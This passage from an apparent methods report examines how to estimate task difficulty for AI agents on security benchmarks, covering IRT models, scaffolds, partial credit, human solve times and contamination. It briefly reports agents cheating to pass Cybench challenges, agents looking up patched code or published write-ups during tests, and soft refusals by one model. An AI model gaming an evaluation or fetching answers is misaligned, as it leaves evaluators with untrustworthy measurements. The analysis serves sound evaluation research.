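No single correction to the task's difficulty can solve this, but the evaluator can fit the model twice, once with refusals counted as failures and once with those attempts left blank. The first fit shows how often the agents succeed as deployed, and the second estimates how hard the task is when they try. The second fit requires someone to identify the refusals, which can be hard. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* describes "soft refusals" by gpt-oss-120b, which offered general strategies for a challenge but did not carry them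 out.

Broken tasks look like the hardest ones in a suite. *CyberEvolver* (2026) dropped eight of NYU CTF Bench's 200 challenges because they would not start, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used only the 33 Cybench challenges that passed an automatic end-to-end check. Luo and colleagues confirm that a reference solution to each new repair task gets full marks, then rebuild and regrade the task in a clean environment. They discard any task that ten rounds of repairs do not fix. Conversely, a fit that counts passes obtained by cheating would make tasks look easier than they are. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), five of 23 Cybench challenges had no honest solution under the basic instructions, and every recorded pass on them came from cheating.

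Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), government AI institutes began with a shared set-up for two benchmarks, Cybench and InterCode. It gave agents ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens, a command line and Python. Each institute then varied particular settings, for example by removing one of the tools or adding instructions to reason step by step.

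### Splitting ability into model and scaffold

If scaffolds matter this much, it makes sense to estimate their effect separately. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, replace an agent's single ability with the sum of two:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ_model + θ_scaffold − b

If a model has an ability of 1 and its scaffold adds 0.5, the agent has a 50% chance of solving a task of difficulty 1.5. The same model's chance falls to 27% with a scaffold that contributes −0.5.

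The split makes it easier to join benchmarks. Two leaderboards rarely share a pairing of model and scaffold, but they often share models or scaffolds, which can serve as anchors. It also makes it possible to predict results for pairings nobody has run, as long as the model and the scaffold each appear elsewhere in the data.

Ge and colleagues tested this on two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2.0. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. For new pairings, the AUC was 0.93 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.92 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Predicting each result from the task's average success rate gave 0.85 and 0.84, and a fit to data that included the results gave 0.95 and 0.94. The split therefore loses little accuracy on these benchmarks.

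The sum assumes that a good scaffold helps every model equally, and does so on every task. The results from Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues raise some doubt about whether scaffolds help equally across tasks. Four of their scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best of the four solved alone, and the fifth added one more. But each scaffold ran only once on each challenge, so luck could account for these differences. Ge and colleagues warn that the sum may stop working as developers train models for particular scaffolds.

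CWE-bench's results are not enough to separate the model's contribution from the scaffold's for Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra. Each of these models runs in a scaffold that no other agent uses, while eight other agents all use OpenCode. To separate the two contributions, an evaluator would have to run the three models in OpenCode, or run at least one of the eight OpenCode models in each of the other three scaffolds.

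### Floors and ceilings

In about two years, Cybench has gone from a floor effect, where tasks are too hard to separate weak agents, to a ceiling effect, where they are too easy to separate strong ones. The best model in the 2024 matrix solved about a quarter of the subtasks on average. The website AI World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly every challenge within 30 attempts and that Claude Mythos Preview solved them all on the first attempt. According to AI World, Anthropic had already called Cybench "no longer useful for tracking capability progression" when it released Opus 4.6.

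The same challenges can still be hard for other models. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, four models solved between 17% and 27% of them, even with ten attempts at each. Cybench remains useful for measuring models at that level.

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on an agent's ability. An agent that solves all 40 challenges in one attempt each could have a true success rate anywhere from about 93% to 100%. If every agent in a panel does this, an evaluator can fit a scale only to weaker agents and has to assume that it also applies to the strongest.

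Benchmarks can hide large differences between models that score near the maximum. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* discusses why many people thought GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview had similar cyber abilities. Some had tested an early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others had used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum, even though Epoch AI considers the later version of Mythos much better at developing exploits.

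One remedy is to make the conditions stricter. The older protocol in *CT0* allowed three attempts of up to 300 interactions and $40 per challenge. Under it, the model alias3 solved 28 of 33 challenges and GPT-5.5 solved 27, a difference far too small to rank them. The newer protocol, with one attempt per subtask and a small budget, lowers the best score to 56%. This restores room for improvement, but a subtask's difficulty now depends partly on how quickly an agent can solve it.

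The other remedy is to add harder tasks, and their spacing matters. Sun and colleagues show that if a benchmark has no tasks in some range of difficulty, an agent can improve within that range without its score changing, however many attempts the evaluator runs. Of the 25 benchmarks they studied, eight had a gap covering at least a tenth of the range from their easiest task to their hardest. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra may be an example from security. Astra improved on the Hard tier but solved nothing in the Elite tier, and tasks of intermediate difficulty might have shown how far its progress extends.

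### What partial credit adds

Partial credit is most useful when pass rates are near zero. In preliminary tests for *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, no agent obtained the final flag on any of the ten core challenges. The paper therefore uses published solutions to divide each challenge into checkpoints, such as gaining a first foothold on the machine. By this measure, average completion ranged from 5% for the weakest model to 35% for the strongest, and from 10% on the hardest challenge to 25% on the easiest.

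An example shows where the extra information comes from. Suppose a challenge has five checkpoints in sequence, and one agent has a 50% chance of passing each checkpoint it reaches while another has a 30% chance. In 30 runs each, the first would find about one flag on average and the second close to none, which is weak evidence of a difference. But they would pass an average of 19% and 9% of the checkpoints, a gap of about two standard errors.

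An ordinary Rasch model cannot use these scores directly. Treating each checkpoint as a separate task would violate the model's independence assumption, because an agent can't pass the third checkpoint without passing the second. Ge and colleagues point to two existing alternatives, the graded response model and the partial credit model, which estimate several difficulties for each task, one for each step up in score. With such a model, an evaluator could see when a challenge has an easy start and one very hard step.

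The choice of checkpoints affects the result. Dividing the easy opening of a challenge into four checkpoints instead of one raises the average completion and makes the challenge look easier. Published solutions may also skip steps or describe only one of several routes.

Grading checkpoints is harder than comparing a string with a flag. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* reports good agreement between people who labelled the same runs, with a kappa of 0.78 (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). It also tested automatic grading, in which one language model summarised each run and another graded the summary. The best combination of models reached a kappa of 0.72 against the human labels, but every combination that used Grok 4.1 Fast for the summaries scored below zero. An evaluator who chose the wrong summariser would base difficulty estimates on almost meaningless labels.

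Partial credit may change scores much more than rankings. Krsteski and colleagues used partial credit to rescore three office and customer-service benchmarks whose tasks each have several checks. On one set of legal tasks, agents passed every check in only 0.2% of attempts, but they passed 29% of the individual checks on average. Rankings hardly changed on any of the three benchmarks, with rank correlations of at least 0.975. Each comparison included only a few agents, and none involved security.

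### Predicting difficulty without running agents

Running agents is expensive, so several groups have tried to predict a task's difficulty from its description. They first fit an IRT model to existing results, then train a second model to predict the fitted difficulties from features of the tasks.

Ge and colleagues use the problem statement, the reference solution, the tests and the state of the code. An open-weight language model converts this material into a list of numbers that represents its content, and another model rates the task on 15 questions, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. Including the solution and tests generally gave better predictions than using the problem statement alone.

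*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* adds to its predictor a measure of how uncertain smaller models are about each next token in Claude Sonnet 4.6's written reasoning about a task. In the paper's example, this takes about 4% of the tokens needed to run agents ten times on each task. Krsteski and colleagues use only text, including the correct answer.

| Source | Measure | New tasks from a known benchmark | Tasks from an unseen benchmark | Security tasks in the data |
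|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues | AUC | 0.76–0.84 | 0.70–0.74 with the best method | None |
| *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* | Rank correlation | 0.40 | 0.23 | At most 40 of 5,230 |
| Krsteski and colleagues | Rank correlation | 0.30 | Not tested | 15 of 11,891 |

The AUC figures overstate how well the predictors estimate task difficulty. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to guessing, but a predictor can score much higher without knowing anything about the tasks, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, giving every task the same difficulty still produces an AUC of 0.72. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark produces 0.81, although this doesn't distinguish harder tasks from easier ones within a benchmark. The right comparison for Ge and colleagues' results is therefore their own baselines,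 which were 0.66–0.73 for new tasks and 0.57–0.64 for unseen benchmarks. Their predictors beat these baselines every time, but by modest margins.

The rank correlations avoid this problem because they compare predicted and fitted difficulties within each benchmark, but they are low. In a variant of the test in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, the predictor ordered 68% of task pairs correctly on known benchmarks and 60% on unseen ones, compared with 50% for guessing. This is accurate enough to help choose which new tasks to test first, but not to replace the tests.

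Evaluators could also use large prediction errors to decide which tasks to inspect for faults. One software task proved 1.4 standard deviations harder for agents than predicted, and an OpenAI audit had found that the task's instructions left out necessary information.

Nobody has established how well these methods work on security tasks, because the datasets contain so few of them. The public part of CWE-bench would allow a first test. Its 100 tasks come with instructions, code, reference repairs, graders and the results of eleven agents, which is everything Ge and colleagues' method requires.

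## Whether people and agents find the same tasks hard

Evaluators often use difficulty for people in place of difficulty for agents. AISI's trend measures task difficulty in expert hours, and the risk model described in the first section ranks Cybench challenges by first solve time. Both assume that the tasks people find hard are also hard for agents.

### Cybench in 2024

When Zhang and colleagues released Cybench, they made an early comparison by giving eight models one attempt at each of its 40 challenges. Of the challenges with first solve times of up to 11 minutes, 73% were solved by at least one model. No model solved a challenge with a longer first solve time, and the longest was nearly 25 hours. Two of the models later had three attempts in each of four scaffolds, and they still solved no challenge with a first solve time above 11 minutes.

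The sharp cut-off is only limited evidence of agreement, because the best model solved just 7 challenges. The results show that the easiest challenges for people were also the easiest for agents, but they can't show whether the rest fall in the same order. The set-up also made long challenges harder. An agent could take at most 15 actions, and it remembered only its instructions and its last three steps. Agents could not solve a challenge that needed more work than that, even if the ideas behind it were simple. When Zhang and colleagues guided the agents through each challenge in steps, one agent recovered the flag of a challenge with a first solve time of just over two hours.

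### Converting agent difficulty into human time

In February 2026, Liu and colleagues published BRIDGE, a method that predicts how long a task takes people from how well AI models do on it. They fitted a 2PL to results from five benchmarks: METR's software tasks, Cybench, and three others that cover software bugs, machine-learning competitions and office work. This put all the tasks on one difficulty scale without using any human times. They then took METR's 170 tasks, which do have human times, and fitted a straight line:

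ln(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line accounts for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of b multiplies the human time by 2.26, and three units multiply it by about 11.5. Liu and colleagues could use the line to predict the human time for any task in the fit from its difficulty.

An R² of 0.81 still allows large errors on individual tasks, because METR's tasks range from single computer operations to long research projects. For example, if one standard deviation of the human times were a factor of 12, the typical error would be a factor of about three.

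Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on Cybench's security tasks, comparing them with the first solve times and with three simpler methods. One method used the share of models that solved each challenge, and the other two used a language model to estimate the time from the challenge's description.

| Method | R² | Predictions between half and double the recorded time |
|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 0.45 | 12 of 13 |
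| Estimates by Gemini 3 Pro | 0.19 | 5 of 13 |
| Estimates by GPT-5.2 | −0.60 | 1 of 13 |
| Success rate | −1.37 | 2 of 13 |

A negative R² means that the errors were larger than if the method had given every challenge the same average time.

### How far the Cybench result can be trusted

The headline figure of 92.3% comes from 12 successes in 13 challenges, a third of the benchmark. That result is compatible with a true rate from 64% to nearly 100%.

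The 13 recorded times also seem to lie close together. An R² of 0.45 means that BRIDGE's squared errors are 55% as large as those from predicting the average time for every challenge. Suppose the twelve good predictions are spread evenly between half and double the recorded time, and the thirteenth is off by a factor of four. The recorded times would then have a standard deviation of only about a factor of two, and predicting their average every time would be within half to double the recorded time for eight or nine of the 13 challenges. Liu and colleagues did not use that average, so getting the overall level right from METR's tasks is a real achievement, but the evidence that BRIDGE puts security challenges in the right order is much weaker.

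Another problem is that Liu and colleagues left out the challenges that no model solved. A challenge that took the first team ten minutes but that every model failed would be the clearest evidence against the method, and this rule removes it. The rule also removes very long challenges that every model failed, which could have supported the method. The models again had only 15 actions per attempt, so the rule probably removed many challenges that they could have solved with more actions.

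The link between METR's tasks and Cybench is also weak. Nine models have results on Cybench, eight of them from OpenAI, and only one of the nine, GPT-4o, has results on METR's tasks. The two are otherwise linked through SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software bugs that shares some models with each. If a model's ability to fix bugs differs from its ability to solve CTF challenges, the whole Cybench scale shifts. A shift of one unit would make every predicted time wrong by a factor of 2.26.

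The most serious problem is that the predicted and recorded times measure different things. The line converts difficulty into the time one skilled person would typically take, as METR measures it, while a first solve time is that of the fastest of many teams. In the earlier example with 100 to 1,000 teams, the first solve was 12 to 24 times faster than the median team's, so a correct prediction should be well above the first solve time. If BRIDGE's predictions match the first solve times, they are probably too short, which would mean that agents find CTF challenges easier than software tasks that take a person equally long.

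Other evidence points to the same mismatch. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) estimated the length of CTF challenges mainly from first solve times, and found much shorter time horizons in security than METR had found in software. Peters agreed with a commenter that using the fastest team's time could explain a significant part of the gap. Liu and colleagues found no such gap on Cybench, perhaps because they had dropped the challenges that were hardest for models.

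The mismatch also makes the comparison with language models unfair. The models were asked how long an experienced researcher working alone would need, so an accurate answer would usually be longer than the first solve time. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did give longer times, and they ordered the challenges roughly correctly. They may not generally overestimate difficulty, since in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026), GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate how hard reading and writing questions were for people.

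BRIDGE's advantage over the success rate is easier to accept. METR's tasks had been attempted by models as weak as GPT-2, while most of the models on Cybench were strong ones from 2025. The same success rate therefore indicates a harder task on Cybench than in METR's set, so the times estimated from it were far too short.

SWE-bench Verified is a larger test, with 500 tasks that people had sorted into four ranges by how long they would take a human. BRIDGE put 41.6% of them in the right range, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.2. However, 261 of the 500 tasks are in the 15-to-60-minute range, so always choosing that range would have been right 52% of the time. BRIDGE's predictions partly follow the order of the ranges, with a weighted kappa of 0.23, but they put most of the 15-to-60-minute tasks in the wrong range.

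### A curve instead of a straight line

BRIDGE assumes that doubling the human time always adds the same amount of difficulty for agents. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in October 2026 on METR's newer set of 228 software tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced the straight line with a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, which can bend but never falls:

b = f(log₂ t) + family effect + remainder

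This is the kind of explanatory IRT model described earlier. Here t is the human time, f is the curve, and the family effect represents what similar tasks have in common.

The curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where a task that takes people 25 minutes is only slightly harder for agents than one that takes 3. A model whose time horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

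Nguyen and Fithian used twelve measures to compare how well the curve and the straight line predicted results on task families left out of the fit, and the curve did better on all of them. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The line and the curve nearly coincide for the strongest models. The data end at tasks of about 30 hours, and the pattern may not hold for longer ones.

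Human time also misses effects specific to each pairing of model and task. Repeated runs of one model on one task agree more often than independent runs would (see the section on IRT), so Nguyen and Fithian allow those runs to be correlated even after accounting for the task's difficulty. For example, one model can consistently solve only the first of two equally hard tasks, while an equally able model consistently solves only the second.

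They propose five questions to ask before trusting a time horizon:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work we care about?
2. Are one ability per model and one difficulty per task enough?
3. Does human time mean the same thing for every task, and is the measurement good?
4. Does human time predict difficulty for agents?
5. Does a given ratio of human times mean the same thing for short tasks as for long ones?

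Nguyen and Fithian assume the answers to the first three questions are yes and test the last two. For METR's software tasks, the time people take predicts difficulty well overall but poorly for tasks that take them between 2 and 30 minutes, so the answer to the fifth question is no for those tasks.

If human time fails these tests, evaluators can still report the models' abilities on the Rasch scale. On METR's data, those abilities match METR's published horizons almost exactly after rescaling (R² = 0.996). The published trend may therefore be a better measure of ability across the whole suite than of human time.

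### What a security version would need

Cybench alone is not enough to repeat this analysis, because its first solve times fail the third question and its 40 tasks are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the true correlation between log human time and agent difficulty were 0.6, the 95% interval would typically be about 0.1 to 0.9 with 13 tasks, 0.4 to 0.8 with 40, and 0.5 to 0.7 with 200.

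Finding a range of human times over which agent difficulty stays flat requires even more data within that range. If tasks of equal human time differ in agent difficulty with a standard deviation of 1.5 logits, comparing 20 tasks of 2 to 8 minutes with 20 tasks of 8 to 30 minutes gives a standard error of about 0.5 logits for the difference in mean difficulty. The evaluator could not distinguish a true rise of 0.5 logits from a flat line.

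A good study would therefore need about 200 security tasks, timed under one protocol and spread evenly from minutes to many hours, and agents ranging from weak to strong. Timing the tasks would be the main expense. At the $200 an hour that the Stanford study offers security experts, four attempts at each task, averaging two hours per attempt, would cost $320,000.

CWE-bench has no published human times, and AISI has timed experts on only part of its suite. Timing people on CWE-bench's 100 public tasks would probably be the easiest way to start comparing people with agents, because the agents' results are already available.

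### Weaker agreement in broader data

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* repeated BRIDGE's calibration on 1,676 tasks from several benchmarks that have human times. The rank correlation between predicted and actual human times was only 0.42, and the average error was a factor of about 2.4, assuming the paper uses natural logarithms. For whole benchmarks left out of the calibration one at a time, the correlation averaged 0.46 but varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

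This need not contradict BRIDGE's R² of 0.81, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.90. Correlations shrink when the tasks cover a narrower range. If the spread of log human times fell to a quarter of its original size and the errors stayed the same size, a correlation of 0.90 would drop to about 0.46. Measurement error also lowers correlations, and most agent-task pairs in this dataset have only one run. Human time can therefore separate a five-minute task from a ten-hour one but still be a poor guide to which of two one-hour tasks agents will find harder.

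In some fields, the link is weak even across a broad set of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work by METR that found a low correlation between human time and AI success in video understanding, and a 2026 study that found the same for a wide range of paid work. The strong link found in software may therefore not hold in security.

Exams allow another comparison, because testers already know how hard the questions are for people. *RIDE* (2025) fitted an IRT model to the answers of 35 language models on mathematics problems. The difficulties it estimated had a rank correlation of only 0.34 with human difficulty ratings. Difficulties estimated from just 11 models, all from the Qwen family, agreed poorly both with the human ratings and with how often models in general got the problems right. A panel of closely related agents could distort a difficulty scale for security tasks in the same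 way.

On school tests, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that models and people agreed most about difficulty on one set of reading questions, where correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.56 depending on the model. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) reviews similar work and concludes that models can reproduce much of the order in which people find questions difficult while misjudging the overall level of difficulty. How well they reproduce the order varies greatly between tests. On a Brazilian exam with 1,031 questions, ten models systematically underestimated the difficulty.

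*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) studied models that grade pupils' short answers and found that they did not reliably do worse on the questions where human graders disagreed. These studies show that difficulty for people and difficulty for models can differ. None of them tested agents that use tools over many steps, so they don't show how large the difference is for security tasks.

### Challenges that people and models both tried

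*AIRTBench* (Dawson, Mulla and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. Its benchmark has 70 CTF challenges about the security of AI systems, from a platform that people also use. Twelve models attempted each challenge, usually ten times, with up to 100 steps per attempt. For 27 of the challenges, the paper also gives the number of people who tried, the number who succeeded and their average time to a solution.

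| Challenge | People who solved it | Average time to solve | Models that solved it at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| puppeteer2 | 76 of 83 | 7 hours | 10 of 12 |
| canadianeh | 10 of 26 | 6 hours | 7 of 12 |
| popcorn | 10 of 26 | 77 hours | 0 of 12 |
| turtle | 4 of 69 | 1,297 hours | 3 of 12 |
| brig2 | 2 of 39 | 2,099 hours | 0 of 12 |
| brig1 | 5 of 90 | 2,440 hours | 0 of 12 |

The times are almost certainly elapsed times rather than hours of work, since 1,297 hours is 54 days. For the hardest challenges, they also come from very few people, only two for brig2. Dawson and colleagues' figure that models were over 5,000 times faster than people on hard challenges depends on these times.

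Dawson and colleagues highlight that three models solved turtle while none of them solved brig1 or brig2. This is weaker evidence of a mismatch than it appears, because each of the three models solved turtle once in ten attempts. If the three challenges were equally hard for models and three successes fell on them at random, all three successes would fall on the same challenge one time in nine.

Across all 27 challenges, people and models agree fairly well on which are hard. The share of people who solved a challenge and the number of models that solved it have a rank correlation of about 0.8 (95% interval roughly 0.6 to 0.9). The correlation with people's average elapsed time is weaker, at about 0.6 in the expected direction (0.2 to 0.8). With so few challenges, this difference could be partly chance. But the share of people who succeed is probably the better guide, because it measures success,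 as the models' results do, and isn't affected by breaks.

Models also succeeded less often on challenges that organisers had labelled as harder. Across all models, 31.7% of attempts succeeded on easy challenges, 10.7% on medium ones and 1.8% on hard ones. These gaps are about 1.4 and 1.9 logits.

### Why the two orders differ

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing time with the chance of success. One task may require six hours of methodical work through a large program, but a person who attempts it is almost certain to finish. Another may take ten minutes for anyone who has the right idea and be impossible for everyone else. First solve times and human times rank the six-hour task as much harder, while an IRT model fitted to successes and failures could rank it as easier, even if all the solvers were people.

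Agents also have advantages that shorten some tasks much more than others. They can read and test quickly without getting bored, which makes long, repetitive work easier for them than for people. They can recall obscure file formats, programming languages and standard techniques that a person would have to look up. They may also recall solutions to challenges in the test.

Being able to guess repeatedly with little effort also helps agents. In AIRTBench, DeepSeek R1 submitted an average of 24.5 wrong flags per run, and Gemini 2.5 Pro submitted 803 in one run. Most people would give up long before that. An agent can't guess a long random flag, but on some challenges it can make up for poor understanding by trying many variations of an approach.

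Other obstacles affect only agents, or affect them much more than people. The six strongest models in AIRTBench never solved a challenge that required fooling an audio model. In the first human–agent contests, many challenges required communicating with another machine, which some scaffolds handled badly. The format of a command can also matter. At least one syntax error appeared in 99.6% of Qwen 32B's runs, compared with 2.9% of o3-mini's. Qwen 32B solved two challenges, and its score probably reflects trouble with the command format more than its knowledge of security. The platform also limits how often a solver may send requests, and 38% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs hit that limit.

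People and agents probably find some of the same tasks hard. Zhang and colleagues thought that the models of 2024 failed on challenges requiring insights that also take experts a long time. The Cybench challenge that took people longest, for instance, requires combining several ideas from cryptography, and no model solved it even with hints. If the need for insight makes a challenge both slow for people and unlikely to be solved by agents, the human and agent difficulty rankings will agree. They will differ more in suites where human time mostly reflects reading, typing and looking things up.

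These explanations are plausible, but nobody has measured how much each contributes on security tasks. They also depend on when the agents are tested. Better tools for handling audio or remote machines could remove an obstacle for agents within months, while the same challenge would stay about as hard for people.

### Testing for differences between people and agents

The test for differential item functioning described in the section on IRT can identify the challenges on which people and agents really differ. For example, 10 of 26 people solved each of two AIRTBench challenges, canadianeh and popcorn, so the estimated difference in difficulty for people is zero. Seven models solved canadianeh and none solved popcorn. With half a success and half a failure added to the models' counts for each challenge to keep the estimate finite, popcorn is about 3.5 logits harder than canadianeh for models.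 The gap between people and models is therefore also about 3.5 logits, with a standard error of about 1.7.

On its own, this result would just pass the usual 5% threshold. But the threshold should be much stricter, because 27 challenges form 351 pairs and this pair stands out for how much its results differ. The people who tried popcorn may also have been stronger or weaker than those who tried canadianeh. Individual records would be needed to tell whether people and models of equal ability differ.

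A proper test would therefore apply the full method, with anchor challenges, to the individual records of a contest that both people and agents entered. The evaluator should then repeat the test on a second event or with new agents, and keep only the differences in difficulty that appear again.

Suppose 200 human teams and 30 independent agents attempt 20 challenges, with typical success rates of 30% for teams and somewhat closer to 50% for agents. The standard error of d, a challenge's extra difficulty for agents, would be about 0.4 logits. With a significance threshold corrected for 20 tests, the evaluator could detect differences of about 1.3 logits, or a factor of nearly four in the odds of success. The campus competition, with twelve agents, is too small to detect differences of this size, especially because the agents shared three models.

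Small samples can also produce absurd estimates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025) used a similar regression to compare stronger and weaker students, and reported a difference of 76.6 logits on one question, which is too extreme to observe in an exam. Such figures typically arise when the groups' results hardly overlap, so that the estimate grows without limit. Putting a prior on d or reporting a lower bound would prevent this.

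Testing a feature shared by many challenges requires less data than testing each challenge separately. An evaluator could label every challenge that involves audio, images or a remote machine before seeing the results, then estimate how much extra difficulty each label adds for agents. These estimates would also show which of the explanations above matter most.

A challenge can fail the test without being faulty. *Finding Words Associated with DIF* (2025) analysed 42,180 school test questions and found that many of the words associated with differential item functioning came from minor topics that the test designers had included on purpose. Similarly, an audio challenge may be unusually hard for agents and still belong in a security suite. The evaluator should keep it and report separate difficulties for people and agents.

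## How access to published solutions distorts difficulty estimates

Agents may also find a challenge easy because they have access to its solution. After a competition, teams publish write-ups that explain step by step how they solved each challenge, and software developers publish fixes for known flaws. Evaluators call it contamination when an agent has access to such material before or during a test. Contamination lets an agent succeed without the skill the evaluator wants to measure, which makes the task look easier than it is.

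### Routes to a solution

Published solutions are hardest to observe when they reach an agent through its training data. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 good write-ups, covering 4,610 challenges from 543 competitions, to train security agents. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), this training raised the success rate of an open model, Qwen3-32B, by 13.1 percentage points across three CTF benchmarks. Most of the gain is presumably real skill, because *Cyber-Zero* excluded write-ups from the competitions covered by its benchmarks. A developer that trains on pages from the whole web may not exclude these write-ups, and its model can then learn both general techniques and answers to specific challenges from them.

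When a task is based on a real flaw, a published patch shows where the flaw was, so it nearly gives away the answer to a repair task and helps with an exploit-reproduction task. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the centre's test records in 2025. They found agents that had looked up or installed newer versions of the code they were supposed to repair.

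Agents can also search the web for solutions during the test. In Peters's 2025 study of time horizons, models looked up CTF write-ups several times before Peters restricted their network access. The study based difficulty on human completion times, so each unnoticed look-up would have lengthened a model's time horizon. In an IRT fit, the look-up would also have made the challenge look easier.

### What recall does to a difficulty estimate

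Suppose a solver has a 30% chance of recalling the answer to a task, and otherwise faces a task 2 logits above its ability. Without recall, it would succeed 12% of the time. With recall, its chance of success is

P = 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.12 = 0.38

An evaluator who knows the solver's ability from other tasks would conclude that this one is only about 0.5 logits above it, because ln(0.38 / 0.62) is about −0.5. The difficulty estimate is 1.5 logits too low. The error depends on how hard the task really is:

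| True difficulty relative to the solver | Success without recall | Success with a 30% chance of recall | Apparent difficulty relative to the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 92% | −2.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 65% | −0.6 |
| 2 | 12% | 38% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2% | 31% | 0.8 |

Recalling published solutions distorts difficulty estimates most for the hardest tasks. If a solver has a 30% chance of recalling the solution, no task can appear more than about 0.85 logits above the solver's ability, so the estimates for very hard tasks bunch together. Even a 10% chance raises success on a task 2 logits above the solver's ability from 12% to 21%, which lowers its estimated difficulty by 0.7 logits.

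Recalling a published solution raises a solver's chance of success, much like the floor that some IRT models include for guessing. Unlike that floor, the effect varies between solvers. For example, a model trained before a write-up came out can't recall it. Recall also flattens a task's curve, because weak solvers succeed more often than their ability predicts. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, reports an IRT analysis of ten language models in which contaminated questions had lower difficulty and flatter curves (lower discrimination). Contamination may not explain all of the difference, because easy, well-known questions may also be more likely to appear online.

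### When a leaked task is an anchor

A leaked task does more harm when it serves as an anchor. Suppose an evaluator estimated the difficulty of several anchors with older agents, before any solutions were public. A new agent of the same ability then attempts them, with a 30% chance of recalling each solution. If each anchor's difficulty is 2 logits above the agent's ability, the agent solves 38% of them instead of 12%. Since the evaluator holds the anchors' difficulties fixed, the new agent looks 1.5 logits more able than the old ones.

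The error also affects tasks whose solutions never leaked. Suppose old and new agents have the same true ability, and only new agents attempt a fresh task 1 logit above it. The evaluator places the task 1 logit above the new agents' inflated ability estimate, and therefore 2.5 logits above the old agents' estimate. An old agent's predicted chance of solving the task is then about 8%, when the true figure is 27%. Running an old agent on the fresh tasks would reveal the error.

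Contamination can also make models appear to improve when they haven't. If three successive generations have the same real ability but recall chances of 10%, 20% and 30% on these anchors, their ability estimates will be about 0.7, 1.1 and 1.5 logits too high.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) treats contamination as differential item functioning between models that have seen a task and models that have not. Dropping the anchors that stand out works well if two out of ten have leaked, and missing those two would shift the scale by only about 0.3 logits. If all ten have leaked to a similar degree, which could easily happen when they all come from one popular benchmark, none stands out.

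### Warning signs and their innocent explanations

A weak agent that solves a very hard task may have seen the answer or been lucky. An agent whose ability is 3 logits below a task's difficulty should still succeed in about 5% of attempts. Repeated successes on the same task are more suspicious, but an agent that is weak overall can still be strong in one field, such as cryptography. Testing it on unpublished tasks from that field would help to distinguish skill from exposure to the answer.

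If a task gets easier relative to other tasks with each generation of models, it may have leaked. Real progress in one speciality would produce the same pattern, and so would better scaffold tools for handling remote machines. Xiao and Cheng show how hard it is to separate exposure from ability. In one dataset of 12 models, nine of 11 benchmarks had no model old enough to serve as an unexposed comparison. In another dataset of 69 models, the unexposed models were few, old and weak. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the estimated effect of exposure was +1.7 or −0.8 depending on how they weighted the questions.

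Evaluators also check whether a model succeeds less often on tasks published after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, than on earlier ones. This comparison can mislead because the newer tasks may be harder or too few. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) had 16 pairings of an agent and a post-cutoff task in each test setting, but they involved only three flaws. The paper warns that a pooled comparison would count the same flaws repeatedly and mix the effect of their age with the effects of their platform and difficulty.

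### Comparisons before and after the cutoff

The largest comparison of this kind, in *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), split exploit-reproduction tasks by whether each flaw became public before or after the model's cutoff. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) did the same for 100 Linux kernel flaws, using an agent that had no internet access and ran at two settings. It also checked that the earlier and later flaws were similar. For example, flaws that depend on precise timing, which are hard to reproduce, made up 24% of each group.

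| Source | Model or setting | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% of 1,419 | 12.5% of 88 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 9.7% of 1,365 | 5.6% of 142 |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% of 1,394 | 8.0% of 113 |
| Wang and colleagues | o4-mini | 2.4% of 1,365 | 2.8% of 142 |
| *Patch-to-PoC* | Medium | 48.3% of 58 | 45.2% of 42 |
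| *Patch-to-PoC* | Extra high | 58.6% of 58 | 52.4% of 42 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the tests were not very sensitive. For the three strongest models on CyberGym, the 95% intervals do not rule out an advantage of roughly 5 to 8 percentage points on the older tasks, which is large relative to success rates of around 10%. In *Patch-to-PoC*, the margin of error on each difference is about ±20 percentage points.

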